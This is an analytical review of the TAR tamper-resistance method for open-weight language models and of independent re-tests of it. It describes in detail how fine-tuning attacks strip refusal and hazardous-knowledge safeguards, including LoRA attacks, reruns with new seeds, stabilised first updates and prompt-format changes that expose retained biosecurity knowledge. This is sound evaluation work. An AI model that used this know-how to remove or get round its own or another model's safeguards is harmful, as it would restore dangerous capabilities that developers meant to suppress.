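Each update raises the probability of the refusal and lowers that of the harmful reply. The last column shows each pair's weight, which depends on how wrongly the model ranks the two replies. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without this weighting could cause a model to degenerate. The weighting also makes the gradient shrink once the model clearly prefers the refusal, unlike the gradient of reversed cross-entropy.

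The last two rows have the same loss, but the attacker has made no progress on the harmful reply in the third row, while in the fourth that reply is e²⁰ times as likely as before. The loss stays low in the fourth row only because the refusal's likelihood has grown by an even larger factor. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that DPO, unlike the entropy loss, doesn't necessarily keep the attacker's loss flat.

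DPO also compares one refusal with only one harmful reply at a time, but a request can have a huge number of harmful answers. A model can rank the refusal higher in every training pair and still comply with a harmful answer that is worded differently.

### Settings

Training for refusal takes 100 outer steps, compared with 750 for knowledge restriction, and uses an outer learning rate of 6 × 10⁻⁵. Each outer step includes one simulated attack, which still lasts 64 steps, for a total of 6,400 simulated attack steps. The three simulated attackers differ only in learning rate, and the retain set is the Magpie-Align instruction data.

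The tamper-resistance weight, λ_TR, is 0.1, compared with 4.0 for biosecurity, and λ_retain is 1.0. The two λ_TR values are not directly comparable because the DPO and entropy losses have different scales, but the choice for refusal looks more cautious.

After this training, Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned the model for another 100 steps on Magpie-Align, without simulated attacks, to improve its conversational ability. Harmless fine-tuning of this kind can weaken refusal, so the extra steps may have made the model less safe. Comparing its scores from just before and just after these steps would show how much.

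The tamper-resistance training succeeded by its own measure. By the end of the 100 outer steps, the attacked model preferred refusals to harmful replies almost every time throughout the simulated attack.

### Results after five attacks

The five test attacks all fine-tune the whole model on 541 conversations in which an assistant complies with harmful instructions. They go through the data ten times, which takes about 170 steps in four of the attacks and 340 in the other. Unlike the text used in most of the knowledge attacks, these conversations were not part of TAR's training. The test is otherwise much narrower than the one for knowledge, with one dataset, one optimizer and no LoRA.

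Tamirisa and colleagues compared TAR with the ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct and three other defenses:

- Representation Rerouting (RR) trains a model so that its internal representations of harmful requests are at right angles to the original ones.
- R2D2 trains a model against automatically generated jailbreak prompts.
- RepNoise pushes the representations of harmful text toward random noise, to make harmful fine-tuning less effective.

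| Model | Starting model | MT-Bench, pre-attack | Attack success rate, pre-attack | Average attack success rate, post-attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 8.1 | 14.7% | 72.5% |
| RR | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 8.0 | 1.4% | 84.8% |
| R2D2 | Zephyr-7B | 6.0 | 25.0% | 78.3% |
| RepNoise | Llama-2-7B | 6.2 | 18.8% | 74.5% |
| TAR | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6.3 | 31.4% | 63.9% |

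After the attacks, the TAR model fulfils the smallest share of harmful requests, but that share is only 8.6 percentage points below the ordinary model's. It still fulfils nearly two thirds of the requests, or 88% as many as the attacked ordinary model. In biosecurity, the attacked TAR model had only 22% of the unprotected model's lead over guessing, compared with 88% for RMU. The two scales differ, but in its resistance to fine-tuning, TAR for refusal looks more like an ordinary unlearning method than like TAR for knowledge.

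TAR can be compared directly only with the ordinary model and RR, because R2D2 started from Zephyr-7B and RepNoise from Llama-2-7B. The scores of R2D2 and RepNoise partly reflect how capable and how compliant those starting models become after harmful fine-tuning. Judging RepNoise would require the score of an unprotected Llama-2-7B after the same five attacks. The different starting models also affect the MT-Bench comparison. TAR's score of 6.3 is close to those of R2D2 and RepNoise, but TAR started from a model that scored 8.1. Tamirisa and colleagues argue that 6.3 is still above the score of some fairly capable open-weight models, and leave the full effect on capabilities to future work.

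RR is the safest of the five models at release but the least safe after the attacks, worse even than the ordinary model it was meant to improve. Its designers built it to resist jailbreaks, which it does very well. A low success rate at release is therefore no evidence that a refusal safeguard will last, just as low forget accuracy at release was no evidence that RMU would last.

TAR's improvement is larger in the paper's main text than in its tables. The text gives an attack success rate after tampering of 61.7% for TAR and above 77% for the ordinary model, RR and R2D2, a gap of at least 15 points. But both tables with refusal results give 63.9% for TAR and 72.5% for the ordinary model, a gap of 8.6 points. The tables' figures are probably correct, since the two tables agree with each other and list every model.

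### Re-runs by other researchers

*TamperBench* repeated the comparison with its own TAR model, trained with a copy of the original code. It used StrongREJECT, which scores responses from 0 to 1 based on whether the model complies and how specific and convincing the harmful answer is. After the same five attacks, the average was 0.717 for TAR and 0.760 for the ordinary model, again a small difference in the same direction as the original result.

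The toolkit also ran a broader set of attacks and searched over 40 configurations for most of them. It kept the most harmful result that reduced the model's general ability by no more than a tenth. Across the malicious attacks, TAR lowered the average score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.85 to 0.79. It made no difference on Qwen3-8B or on the version of Llama-3-8B without instruction training.

In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) got a better result for TAR on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. After a fine-tuning attack, the ordinary model fulfilled 76.6% of harmful requests and the TAR model fulfilled 50.4%, the lowest rate among the five existing defenses they tested. The RepNoise model, this time built from the same starting model, fulfilled 75.8%, so RepNoise gave almost no protection.

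Several differences could explain why TAR's advantage is 26 points here and only 9 in the original tests. The attack was milder in one respect, since only a tenth of its training examples were harmful. Kuo and colleagues also trained TAR for 750 outer steps, although their simulated attacks were shorter, at 4 to 16 steps. They used different requests and a different automated judge. TAR also lowered their model's MMLU score to 47.4%, compared with 68.0% for the ordinary model.

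### A less safe model at release

Before any attack, TAR more than doubled the success rate of harmful requests, from 14.7% to 31.4%. The training objective helps explain this increase, because the DPO loss applies only to the attacked weights and the retain loss covers only harmless conversations, so nothing directly rewards the released model for refusing. The biosecurity model trained without Random Mapping had the same problem.

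Kuo and colleagues' results before any attack are mixed. On two sets of harmful requests, their TAR model complied less often than the ordinary one, slightly on the first (4% against 5%) and clearly on the second (5% against 13%). On HarmBench, which Tamirisa and colleagues also used, Kuo and colleagues' results table gives 29% for TAR and 7% for the ordinary model. But their abstract puts the protected models below 10%, so the HarmBench figure needs some caution.

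Tamirisa and colleagues say they did not prioritize the success rate before attack, and they suggest combining TAR with a strong initial safeguard such as RR. That might well lower the rate at release, as Random Mapping did for knowledge. It is much less clear whether it would help after an attack, because RR alone does so badly there.

For a developer, the rate at release matters a great deal, because many people who misuse a model will never fine-tune it. Suppose a share f of all harmful requests goes to fine-tuned copies and the rest to the model as released. With the averages in the table, TAR reduces the total number of fulfilled requests only if

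8.6 f > 16.7 (1 − f)

which means that f has to be above about 66%. This treats all requests as equally harmful. If the worst misuse comes mainly from people willing to fine-tune, the threshold is lower. But for a general-purpose chat model, these figures make the TAR version hard to recommend over the ordinary one, even before counting the loss of 1.8 points on MT-Bench.

### Why the gain is smaller than for knowledge

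The most likely reason is that a refusal safeguard leaves the knowledge in the model, so an attacker can remove the safeguard just by changing which reply the model gives. The 541 conversations in the test attacks probably contain few of the answers to HarmBench's requests, yet the attacks raised the share of requests the ordinary model fulfilled from 14.7% to 72.5%, so the model must already have contained the knowledge for most of those answers.

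TAR's knowledge safeguard disrupts the model's processing of a whole subject, and the attacker has to restore that processing. A defender can't easily do the same for refusal, because harmful requests cover fraud, harassment, weapons and much else. A model that made random predictions on all those subjects would be useless for ordinary conversation.

Shorter training may also have contributed, but it is a weaker explanation. After 100 outer steps, the attacked model already preferred the refusal in nearly all training pairs, so more steps with the same data and loss had little left to improve. The safeguard failed with different conversations, longer attacks and freely written answers. More varied simulated attacks would address that more directly than a longer run. Kuo and colleagues' better result with 750 outer steps is some evidence that longer training helps, but too many other things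 changed to attribute the improvement to the number of steps.

Kuo and colleagues also tested their TAR models with attacks that involve no fine-tuning. Attack success rates generally rose, though usually by less than for the other models tested. They argue that safeguards will remain exploitable unless they remove the knowledge behind harmful answers instead of only suppressing the answers.

For pathogens or chemical weapons, that is a good reason to prefer restricting knowledge. Doing so helps much less with requests that need no specialized knowledge, such as writing a threatening message. For those requests, refusal is still the main safeguard available in the weights, and TAR makes it only modestly more durable.

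## How long the safeguard survives fine-tuning

TAR's simulated attacks last 64 steps, but someone who has downloaded the model can fine-tune it for as long as they like. Tamirisa and colleagues therefore tested their finished models with much longer attacks, and in September 2024 they reported resistance to as many as 5,000 steps. Two faults were then found in the original experiments, and Qi and colleagues broke the safeguard by repeating some of the original attacks. In the final version of the paper, from February 2025, Tamirisa and colleagues claimed resistance to hundreds of steps.

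### The test attacks

The final version uses 26 test attackers for biosecurity and 24 each for chemical security and cybersecurity. Each attack lasts 500 steps, and Tamirisa and colleagues ran it three times with different random seeds, which determine random choices in training such as the order of the text. For biosecurity, that makes 78 fine-tuning runs for each model tested.

| Kind of attack on the biosecurity model | Number |
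|---|---|
| Pile forget text, AdamW, all weights, with various learning rates, schedules and batch sizes | 12 |
| Pile forget text, other optimizers | 6 |
| Pile forget text, LoRA | 2 |
| Retain text only | 2 |
| Forget text and retain text in sequence | 2 |
| WMDP text that TAR never trained on | 2 |

The chemistry and cybersecurity suites have the same structure, without the attacks on unfamiliar text.

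This suite of 26 attacks is broad for 2024, when many papers on such defenses tested only a few. But 20 of the attacks train on the same 6,046 passages, the part of the Pile forget set available to the attacker, so the suite is less varied than its size suggests. An attack that uses 64 passages per step goes through them about five times in 500 steps.

Some of the 20 attacks may also be weak. The attacks with other optimizers use the same learning rates as those with AdamW, which rescales each weight's update so that even a weight with a tiny gradient moves noticeably. Plain stochastic gradient descent doesn't rescale updates, so at the same learning rate it may hardly change a model with eight billion weights. If so, surviving the attack is only weak evidence that the safeguard resists fine-tuning.

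### The loss plateau

The most striking early evidence for TAR came from a single attack on the biosecurity model. The attacker's loss stayed above 7 for all 1,000 steps, about 16 times the length of the attacks simulated during training, and stopped falling after step 200. The same attack on a model protected with LLMU took fewer than 20 steps to bring the loss into the range where hazardous knowledge usually returns.

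A loss of 7 is very high, equivalent to giving the correct next token a probability of about one in 1,100. A model that predicted each token only from how common it is would do roughly as well. After 1,000 steps of training on biology text, the attacked model could therefore barely predict English, which is a broader failure than lacking information about biology.

Tamirisa and colleagues then trained models with simulated attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, and attacked each model for 1,000 steps with biology text not used in its training. In each case the attacker's loss stayed on a plateau for a while before it dropped. Longer simulated attacks tended to make this plateau higher and longer. Henderson and colleagues had also found that longer simulated attacks made their method, MLAC, generalize better.

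The researchers chose 64 steps to balance robustness against training compute. The experiment does not show whether the plateau would keep growing at 128 or 256 steps.

These curves are only an indirect guide to WMDP accuracy. Tamirisa and colleagues say accuracy often, but not always, recovers when the loss falls far enough. The 1,000-step curve also comes from a single run, which proved to be very important.

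### LoRA and unfamiliar learning rates

In the paper's own tests, the biosecurity model is not robust to LoRA, and it is less robust to learning rates that the simulated attackers did not use.

LoRA is the more serious problem. The two LoRA attacks on the biosecurity model raised its accuracy to 68% and 62% within the final version's 500-step limit, recovering 95% and 81% of the original model's advantage over random guessing. Qi and colleagues later confirmed that LoRA largely breaks the safeguard.

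LoRA is one of the most common ways to fine-tune a language model because it needs much less memory than changing every weight. An attacker with a single graphics processor might choose it for that reason alone, without knowing anything about TAR. *TamperBench* names LoRA as one of the methods that make tampering increasingly accessible.

### Two faults in the original experiments

The first fault was that the retain data was contaminated with many biology-related examples, according to Qi and colleagues. Tamirisa and colleagues therefore replaced their first biosecurity model, TAR-Bio-v1, with TAR-Bio-v2.

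With such examples in the retain set, the two halves of the training objective conflicted. The tamper-resistance loss pushed the attacked model toward uncertainty about biology, while the retain loss trained the released model to answer biology questions well, at least when they were phrased as instructions. TAR-Bio-v1 could therefore keep knowledge that it showed in one format but not in another.

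The second fault was in the code that feeds text to the model. The program was set to use a random order, but Qi and colleagues found that a later step could replace it with a fixed order or reset the random seed to a default value. According to the final version, the test attacks then used the text in the same order as the simulated attacks during training.

A test attack using text from the defender's training could therefore begin with the same batches, in the same order, that the defender had trained against. The overlap could cover only about the first 64 steps, because no simulated attack was longer. But if the safeguard works mainly by disrupting the start of an attack, those steps matter most. The fault also hid how much the results depended on chance, because repeated runs would have used the same batch order.

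A data order repeated from training cannot explain every case in which the safeguard held. The attacks that used the held-back WMDP text also failed, and no simulated attacker had seen that text during training.

### How the results and the claim changed

The abstract of the September 2024 version said that adversaries could not remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". The final version claims resistance for hundreds of steps. It drops the two 5,000-step attacks, which used unfamiliar text, and shortens the other attacks from 1,000 steps to 500.

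The table compares TAR's results in the two versions. All figures are percentages.

| Domain | Version | Retain accuracy, pre-attack | Forget accuracy, pre-attack | Forget accuracy, post-attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | September 2024 | 54.9 | 24.0 | 31.3 |
| | Final | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |
| Chemical security | September 2024 | 57.9 | 29.2 | 27.6 |
| | Final | 56.5 | 28.4 | 27.1 |
| Cybersecurity | September 2024 | 55.8 | 26.3 | 29.5 |
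| | Final | 60.7 | 23.6 | 28.6 |

Between the two versions, the averages changed much less than the claim did. In biosecurity, post-attack accuracy rose by 3.9 points, from 31.3% to 35.2%, but pre-attack accuracy rose by 4.1 points, so the attacks added about seven points in both versions. In the other two domains, the averages fell slightly.

TAR's advantage over other methods also barely changed. The four comparison methods that do not simulate attacks have the same biosecurity scores before tampering in both versions, so their models were probably the same. Their average accuracies after tampering were 3 to 9 points higher in the final version. The gap between TAR and the most durable of the four was 25.9 points in September and 26.1 points in the final version.

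Unexpectedly, shorter attacks recovered more from the comparison models, possibly because 1,000 steps go through the 6,046 passages more than ten times. That much repetition may damage a model's ability to answer questions even as its loss on the passages keeps falling. If so, the longest attack is not necessarily the most dangerous, so resistance to 5,000 steps may not be a stronger result than resistance to 500.

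The table can't be used to isolate the effect of either fault, because too much else changed. The biosecurity model had new retain data, and the tests had new lengths and orderings. The sets of simulated attackers also changed, from nine to six in chemistry and from four to six in cybersecurity. The new cybersecurity attackers train only on retain text, and the cybersecurity model now scores better on all three measures. The improvement could be due to the new attackers, the cleaner data or both.

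### Running the same attack more than once

Qi and colleagues at Princeton and Google published their tests in December 2024. They used the released biosecurity models and the original attack code, which they fixed so that it shuffled the text. They tested TAR-Bio-v2 by default because its developers asked them to.

Qi and colleagues began with three attacks from the original suite, each 1,000 steps long. In the original results, two had failed completely and the third had reached about 45% on the biosecurity questions. They ran each attack five times with different random seeds, and the best run of each scored above 60%, not far below the model without a safeguard.

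The originally reported results all fell within the range of the five runs, so they were not wrong as single measurements. But identical attacks varied so much in outcome that a single run gave almost no information about the worst case. An attacker can run the same program repeatedly and keep the best model. If an attack works one time in three, five tries give an 87% chance of at least one success.

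Repeating the attack also takes little compute. Qi and colleagues estimated that a 1,000-step attack with 64 passages per step takes about 9 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. Pretraining a model of this size on 15 trillion tokens, roughly the amount Meta used for Llama 3, takes about 7 × 10²³. Five attempts therefore use less than one hundred-thousandth of the compute needed for pretraining, well within what TAR's threat model allows.

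Qi and colleagues also found that the same attacks were generally more stable and more successful when run with a widely used training library instead of the original code. They saw a similar pattern with RepNoise. A defender who writes the attack code can easily make the attack too weak by accident, which makes the defense look stronger than it is.

They also made minor changes to one of the original attacks, which did not increase the computation it required. The modified attack largely restored the model's accuracy in every run, whereas the original sometimes failed.

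### Knowledge that a change of format revealed

TAR-Bio-v1's biosecurity knowledge was partly accessible without any fine-tuning. The standard WMDP procedure presents each question as plain text. Qi and colleagues also tried Llama 3's chat format, which people normally use with such a model, and a marker for the start of a text. The table shows the percentage of biosecurity questions answered correctly, still judged by the probabilities of the four answer letters.

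| Question format | No safeguard | TAR-Bio-v1 | TAR-Bio-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 71.1 | 24.0 | 28.1 |
| With opening marker | 73.2 | 39.8 | 24.3 |
| With chat format | 56.5 | 30.0 | 25.1 |
| With both | 50.2 | 35.4 | 25.1 |

Adding the marker alone raised TAR-Bio-v1's score from 24.0% to 39.8%. The chat results understate the models' knowledge, since even the model without a safeguard falls to 50.2% when the question has both additions. In the chat format, TAR-Bio-v1 usually wrote free text instead of starting with an answer letter, so the letter probabilities at the first position did not reliably indicate its answer. Qi and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o, and separately human readers, identify the answer from the full response. TAR-Bio-v1 scored above 45% with both methods.

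That is more than 40% of the original model's lead over guessing, in a model whose official score was below chance. The contaminated retain data is the likely cause. TAR-Bio-v2 stays between 24% and 29% in all four formats, and reading its full answers did not raise its score. The correction therefore fixed a real flaw, and the 24.0% reported in September 2024 was less meaningful than the 28.1% that replaced it.

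### Recovery without the missing subject

TAR-Bio-v2 passed the format test, but it may still have contained the knowledge. Qi and colleagues propose a more demanding check, which is to train the model on text that lacks the knowledge. If the model has lost the knowledge, this training should not bring it back.

TAR-Bio-v2 failed this check. Fine-tuning it on the retain text alone largely restored its biosecurity accuracy, with both the original code and the evaluators' own. The model may have learned some relevant facts from this text, which comes from the same part of the Pile as the forget text, but such general passages are unlikely to teach it most of what it needs to answer expert-level biosecurity questions.

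Results from the other two domains weaken that argument. TAR-Bio-v2 had also lost accuracy in chemistry and cybersecurity, which its training was not meant to restrict. In some runs, fine-tuning on the biology forget text restored its accuracy in all three domains. That text contains almost nothing about computer security, so the model's knowledge of the subject must have still been in the weights, and fine-tuning only made it usable again.

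The safeguard seems to survive some harmless fine-tuning. In the September 2024 version, Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned their first biosecurity model, TAR-Bio-v1, for 800 steps on economics text. Its accuracy on economics questions rose from 56.7% to 64.2%, while its accuracy on biosecurity questions stayed at 24.0%. The biosecurity score is weak evidence that the knowledge was gone, because it came from the standard question format, which failed to reveal much of the model's knowledge.

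### The spike at the start of an attack

If the knowledge is still in the weights, something else must have stopped the failed attacks. Qi and colleagues looked for the cause in each attack's loss and gradient size.

In the original attacks, the loss on biology text jumped sharply during the first few steps, when it should have begun to fall. The gradients in those steps were extremely large. Qi and colleagues suspect that these gradients caused large, unintended changes to the weights and broke the model. The attacker then had to repair the model before teaching it anything, and in some runs the repair never succeeded.

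They tested this idea with the attack variant they had designed to keep the first updates stable. The spike largely disappeared, and the loss then fell smoothly toward zero, whereas in the original paper it had stayed above 7 throughout the 1,000-step attack. The accuracy results had also shown that the variant succeeded much more consistently.

This is fairly strong evidence, because the researchers made a prediction from the spike, changed the attack to remove it, and got the result they expected. They still conclude cautiously that TAR's effectiveness "may rely on the instability" of the first steps. Their attack changed how the weights moved throughout the run, not only at the beginning, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the spike.

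The size of the gradients is probably not the whole cause either. All of these attacks use AdamW, which rescales updates so that a huge gradient doesn't directly produce a huge step. But a very large gradient also means that the loss changes steeply around the starting weights, so even a step of normal size can increase the loss a lot.

This outcome is consistent with TAR's objective, which a model can satisfy by breaking down under attack. It may also be easier for training to find weights that collapse under the first few ordinary updates than weights that contain no knowledge of biology. The plateau fits this explanation too, since a collapse would leave a model that can barely predict English.

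The explanation might extend to LoRA. The matrices that LoRA adds have no effect on the model at the start, and they restrict the directions in which the weights can move afterward. This could prevent the collapse that full fine-tuning causes. The idea is untested for TAR in the work discussed here, but it would explain why LoRA succeeded when so many attacks using the same text failed.

### The reply and the 500-step limit

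Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge both faults in the final version of their paper. They repeated an attack five times to see how much its outcome depended on chance. The results were consistent for the first 500 steps and diverged after that, so they limited the final tests to 500 steps and claim resistance to hundreds of steps instead of thousands. They also argue that developers can patch weaknesses by adding successful attacks to training, as they did themselves with the mixed attack.

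Both sides found that the result of a 1,000-step attack can vary widely from run to run, which rules out the original claim that the safeguard resists thousands of steps. Qi and colleagues' attacks lasted 1,000 steps, so they did not directly refute the narrower claim. A defense that reliably holds for 500 steps of an ordinary attack would be progress over methods that fail within 20.

However, the 500-step limit is based on where the runs began to diverge, not on where an attacker would stop. Someone who can run 500 steps can almost always run 1,000, which takes twice as long on the same hardware. The safeguard behaves predictably up to 500 steps, but that gives a developer little reason to expect that misuse would stay within the limit.

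TAR resists most of the tested attacks for 500 steps but fails badly against a few that are just as easy to run. Eight of the 26 biosecurity attacks ended at 43% or more, including both LoRA attacks.

Patching is also a weaker answer to this criticism than to a single successful attack. In principle, a defender could add LoRA and more stable attacks to the simulated ones. But if TAR works mainly by making the first updates destructive, an attack that avoids such updates removes the basis of the defense. To resist it, training would have to find another kind of protection, and the mixed-attack experiment does not show that one exists. Rerunning TAR with stable simulated attackers would be a good way to find out.

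### Later tests of TAR models

*Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Zhang, 2025), a master's thesis at MIT, tested TAR against both full fine-tuning and methods that train only a small number of parameters. TAR made models more resistant than they were without safeguards, but the same attack could succeed with some initializations and fail with others. Zhang considers this a critical security risk because one success is enough for misuse.

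Che and colleagues' comparison of eight unlearning methods gives the most favorable independent result. They tested eight checkpoints from their own TAR training, along with the public TAR-Bio-v2, and reported results for the model that best balanced unlearning and general ability. It scored 28% on the biosecurity questions before any attack. The strongest of six tampering attacks, which included LoRA and full fine-tuning, raised this only to 36%. The other seven methods all reached at least 57% under attack.

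The same model scored 0.12 on MT-Bench, where 1 is a perfect score, compared with 0.78 for the original model. Che and colleagues also read some of its answers and concluded that it often struggled with basic fluency. On their combined measure of successful unlearning, where 1 is ideal and the original model gets 0, it scored 0.09, the lowest of the eight methods.

Poor fluency at release does not fully explain why TAR's model resisted the attacks. Gradient difference, another method in the comparison, raises the loss on forget text and lowers it on retain text. It left a model with a fluency score of 0.13, almost the same as that of TAR's model, and a similar MMLU score, yet the best tampering attack restored its biosecurity accuracy to 67%. TAR's training against simulated attacks must therefore have contributed to its resistance.

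The 36% also looks inconsistent with the results above 60% that Qi and colleagues obtained. The two groups may have attacked the same model, since the scores of 28% on biosecurity and 54% on MMLU match those of TAR-Bio-v2. The difference more likely comes from the attacks. Che and colleagues wanted efficient attacks that would work across many models and did not adapt them to TAR. Qi and colleagues repeated their attacks with several seeds and studied how the defense worked. The strongest attack in a fixed set can still fall far short of what a determined attacker could achieve.

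*TamperBench* also compared refusal in 21 open-weight models, including the TAR model released by its developers. After the same kind of search over attack settings, all 21 had a worst-case StrongREJECT score above 0.74.

*TamperBench* also cites a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that papers on tampering defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but that even the best defenses last only several hundred steps when other researchers test them.

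## What the model loses in general ability

Tamirisa and colleagues use MMLU to measure how much general ability models lose when trained with TAR's knowledge safeguards. Their three models lose an average of 10.6 points. The biosecurity model still answers about 55% of the questions correctly, which suggests it is weaker but usable. The damage is much greater on tests that require the model to write its answers.

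### Choosing a letter and writing an answer

The scoring program for MMLU, like the one for WMDP, only compares the probabilities of the four answer letters with each other, so it doesn't matter if all four are tiny. Suppose a model gives the right letter a probability of 0.2%, each wrong letter 0.1%, and spreads the other 99.5% over the rest of its vocabulary. The program marks the answer as correct, although someone who asked the model the question would get one of the four letters only once in 200 tries.

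To write text, a model must choose an acceptable token at every step, and each choice affects the next. If every token had a 1% chance of making the text go wrong, only 13% of 200-token answers would finish without going wrong. TAR's retain loss does little to train the model to recover from such errors, because it only trains the model to continue existing text, never text the model has just produced.

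Qi and colleagues ran a wider set of tests on the two released biosecurity models and on Llama-3-8B-Instruct without the safeguard. MT-Bench scores are out of ten, and the other figures are percentages.

| Test | What it measures | No safeguard | TAR-Bio-v1 | TAR-Bio-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice knowledge in 57 subjects | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| GSM8K | Grade-school arithmetic word problems | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
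| MATH | Harder mathematics problems | 20.4 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| BBH | Reasoning tasks chosen for their difficulty | 56.1 | 3.4 | 24.9 |
| HumanEval | Completing short computer programs | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| TruthfulQA | Truthful and informative written answers | 44.2 | 27.6 | 31.6 |
| MT-Bench | Conversation over several turns | 6.8 | 5.6 | 5.3 |

The loss on MMLU is close to the one reported in the original paper. But TAR-Bio-v2 also does much worse than the original model on benchmarks unrelated to pathogens. It solves fewer than one in fifteen of the GSM8K problems that the original model could solve. Its scores on BBH and HumanEval are less than half of the original model's, and its score on MATH is about a fifth.

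Some of the lost points could come from formatting. The GSM8K scoring program looks for the final number after a fixed marker, so a correct answer in another form counts as wrong. But the sample outputs that Qi and colleagues print show a more serious problem. Asked a question about selling duck eggs, TAR-Bio-v2 started with the right number of eggs and then produced fragments of words, code and punctuation. Its reply to a BBH question was coherent for about a sentence, then became a similar mixture in several languages.

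*TamperBench* separates formatting errors from wrong answers on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, for which the model writes out its answer. A released TAR model scored 18%, compared with about 45% for the original model. It gave no answer letter in 22% of its replies, usually because it wrote out the text of an option instead. When a language model graded the replies by their content, the score rose only to 24%. Formatting therefore accounts for about six of the roughly 27 points lost, and wrong answers account for the rest.

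### Sensitivity to the form of the prompt

The scores in the table favor TAR because Qi and colleagues ran each test with and without the marker that tells Llama 3 where a text begins, and generally reported the better result. Adding the marker lowered TAR-Bio-v2's score from 4.8% to 0.1% on GSM8K, from 24.9% to 0.2% on BBH, and from 21.1% to zero on HumanEval. But it raised the model's MT-Bench score from 2.3 to 5.3, so the scores in the last column don't all come from the same format. The marker changed the original model's scores by a few points at most on nearly every test.

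Software for running Llama 3 normally adds this marker automatically, so someone who gave TAR-Bio-v2 the start of a program to complete would probably get the worse result without knowing why.

The format may also explain a disagreement about how well the model converses. An MT-Bench score of 5.3 suggests mediocre but coherent conversation, whereas Che and colleagues found poor fluency and a score of 0.12 out of 1 in what may have been the same model. If Che and colleagues left out the marker, their result should be compared with the 2.3 that Qi and colleagues got without it, which is much closer.

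The final version of TAR's paper came out two months after these results but adds no written-answer tests of the knowledge models. Its abstract still describes the method as preserving benign capabilities, which is hard to defend for TAR-Bio-v2.

### Harmless biology

The model loses the most ability on topics close to the restricted subject. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4o write 100 basic biology questions, such as "What is microbiology?", and checked that none would help anyone make a weapon. TAR-Bio-v2 often answered with nonsense. Qi and colleagues measured this by calculating the perplexity of the answers under GPT-2, an older language model.

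Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a model to predict:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ ln p_i )

Here N is the number of tokens in the text, and p_i is the probability that the measuring model, GPT-2, gave to token i. If GPT-2 gave every token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity would be 4, equivalent to choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Fluent English has a much lower perplexity than random words.

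| Prompt format | No safeguard | TAR-Bio-v1 | TAR-Bio-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.8 | 5.0 | 16.4 |
| With opening marker | 3.4 | 3.2 | 91.6 |
| With chat format | 5.8 | 2.4 | 45.0 |
| With both | 6.0 | 7.1 | 59.0 |

The paper's main text reports a plain-text perplexity of 16.4 for TAR-Bio-v2, the least severe of the model's four results. In the chat format with the opening marker, which is how people usually talk to such a model, its perplexity is about ten times that of the original model.

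Perplexity doesn't measure whether an answer is correct, and it can miss some failures. Text that repeats the same characters is easy to predict, so its perplexity can be low. One of TAR-Bio-v2's printed answers, to a request to define enzymes, ends in this kind of repetition. TAR-Bio-v1's perplexity of 2.4, well below the original model's 5.8, may also reflect repetition rather than unusually good prose.

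TAR-Bio-v1 did much better on these questions, probably because biology examples had contaminated its retain data. Removing those examples closed a gap in the safeguard, but they had also preserved the model's ability to answer ordinary biology questions. Without them, a request to define enzymes is clearly among those that TAR trains the model to be unable to handle.

After the cleaning, TAR-Bio-v2 scores higher than TAR-Bio-v1 on GSM8K, BBH and HumanEval. The two models come from separate training runs, so some of the differences between them could be chance, but the difference in biology is large and has a plausible cause. A developer could try adding carefully screened harmless biology back to the retain set, though TAR-Bio-v1 shows how easily this can bring back restricted knowledge.

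### More compliance with harmful requests

TAR-Bio-v2 also complies with more harmful requests in general than the original model does. On SORRY-Bench, a set of 450 harmful instructions in 45 categories, it fulfilled 32.2%, compared with 22.2% for the original. On HEx-PHI, which has 330 instructions and counts only answers that GPT-4 gives the highest of five harmfulness ratings, the rate was 18.8%, compared with 4.3%. TAR-Bio-v1 was worse, at 58.3% and 29.9%. On both tests, Qi and colleagues reported results for the prompt format with the lower harmful rate.

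They suggest that the model partly forgot its refusal training, as models often do when developers fine-tune them for something else. This explanation is likely, because nothing in TAR's objective for knowledge rewards refusing. The increase also shows that the model, despite its general breakdown, can still write some answers that a judge considers fully harmful.

Releasing such a model would make it harder to get help with pathogens but easier to get help with many other kinds of harm. More refusal training after TAR might fix this, but that is also fine-tuning, and harmless fine-tuning has restored TAR-Bio-v2's hazardous knowledge in some tests, so the developer would have to retest the safeguard afterward.

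### How much protection the lost ability buys

A developer can reduce the damage by lowering λ_TR, the weight on the tamper-resistance loss. In Tamirisa and colleagues' biosecurity comparison, raising the weight from 1 to 4 improved protection after attacks by 4.7 points but lowered general knowledge by 7.8 points. Forget accuracy before attacks changed little, from 29.3% to 28.1%.

TAR achieves most of its benefit at a weight of 1. Average forget accuracy after attacks is 39.9%, 21.7 points lower than with Random Mapping alone, and training against attacks does not reduce retain accuracy any further.

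The higher weight is even harder to justify against a capable attacker, because at a weight of 4 the best LoRA attack still brought biosecurity accuracy back to 68%, nearly the original level. A weight of 1 looks like the better choice for most developers, but the paper doesn't give the results of individual attacks at that weight, and it measures ability only with MMLU. Qi and colleagues tested only the released models, so it remains unclear whether a model trained with a weight of 1 can solve arithmetic problems or explain what an enzyme is.

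### Fine-tuning for ordinary purposes

People often choose an open-weight model so that they can adapt it, and a safeguard that prevents all further learning would remove much of the reason for releasing the weights. For the final version of their paper, Tamirisa and colleagues reran their economics test on the corrected biosecurity model and the chemistry model, with two passes through the data. They measured the effect with MMLU's high-school microeconomics and macroeconomics questions.

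| Model | Economics accuracy, before and after | Forget accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 59.7% → 64.7% | 28.1% → 30.1% |
| Chemical security | 58.6% → 62.8% | 28.4% → 27.5% |

Both models improved in economics, and neither regained much restricted knowledge. With about 1,270 biosecurity questions, a two-point change is not much more than noise. The improvement in economics is good evidence that a TAR model can still learn from text far from the restricted subject.

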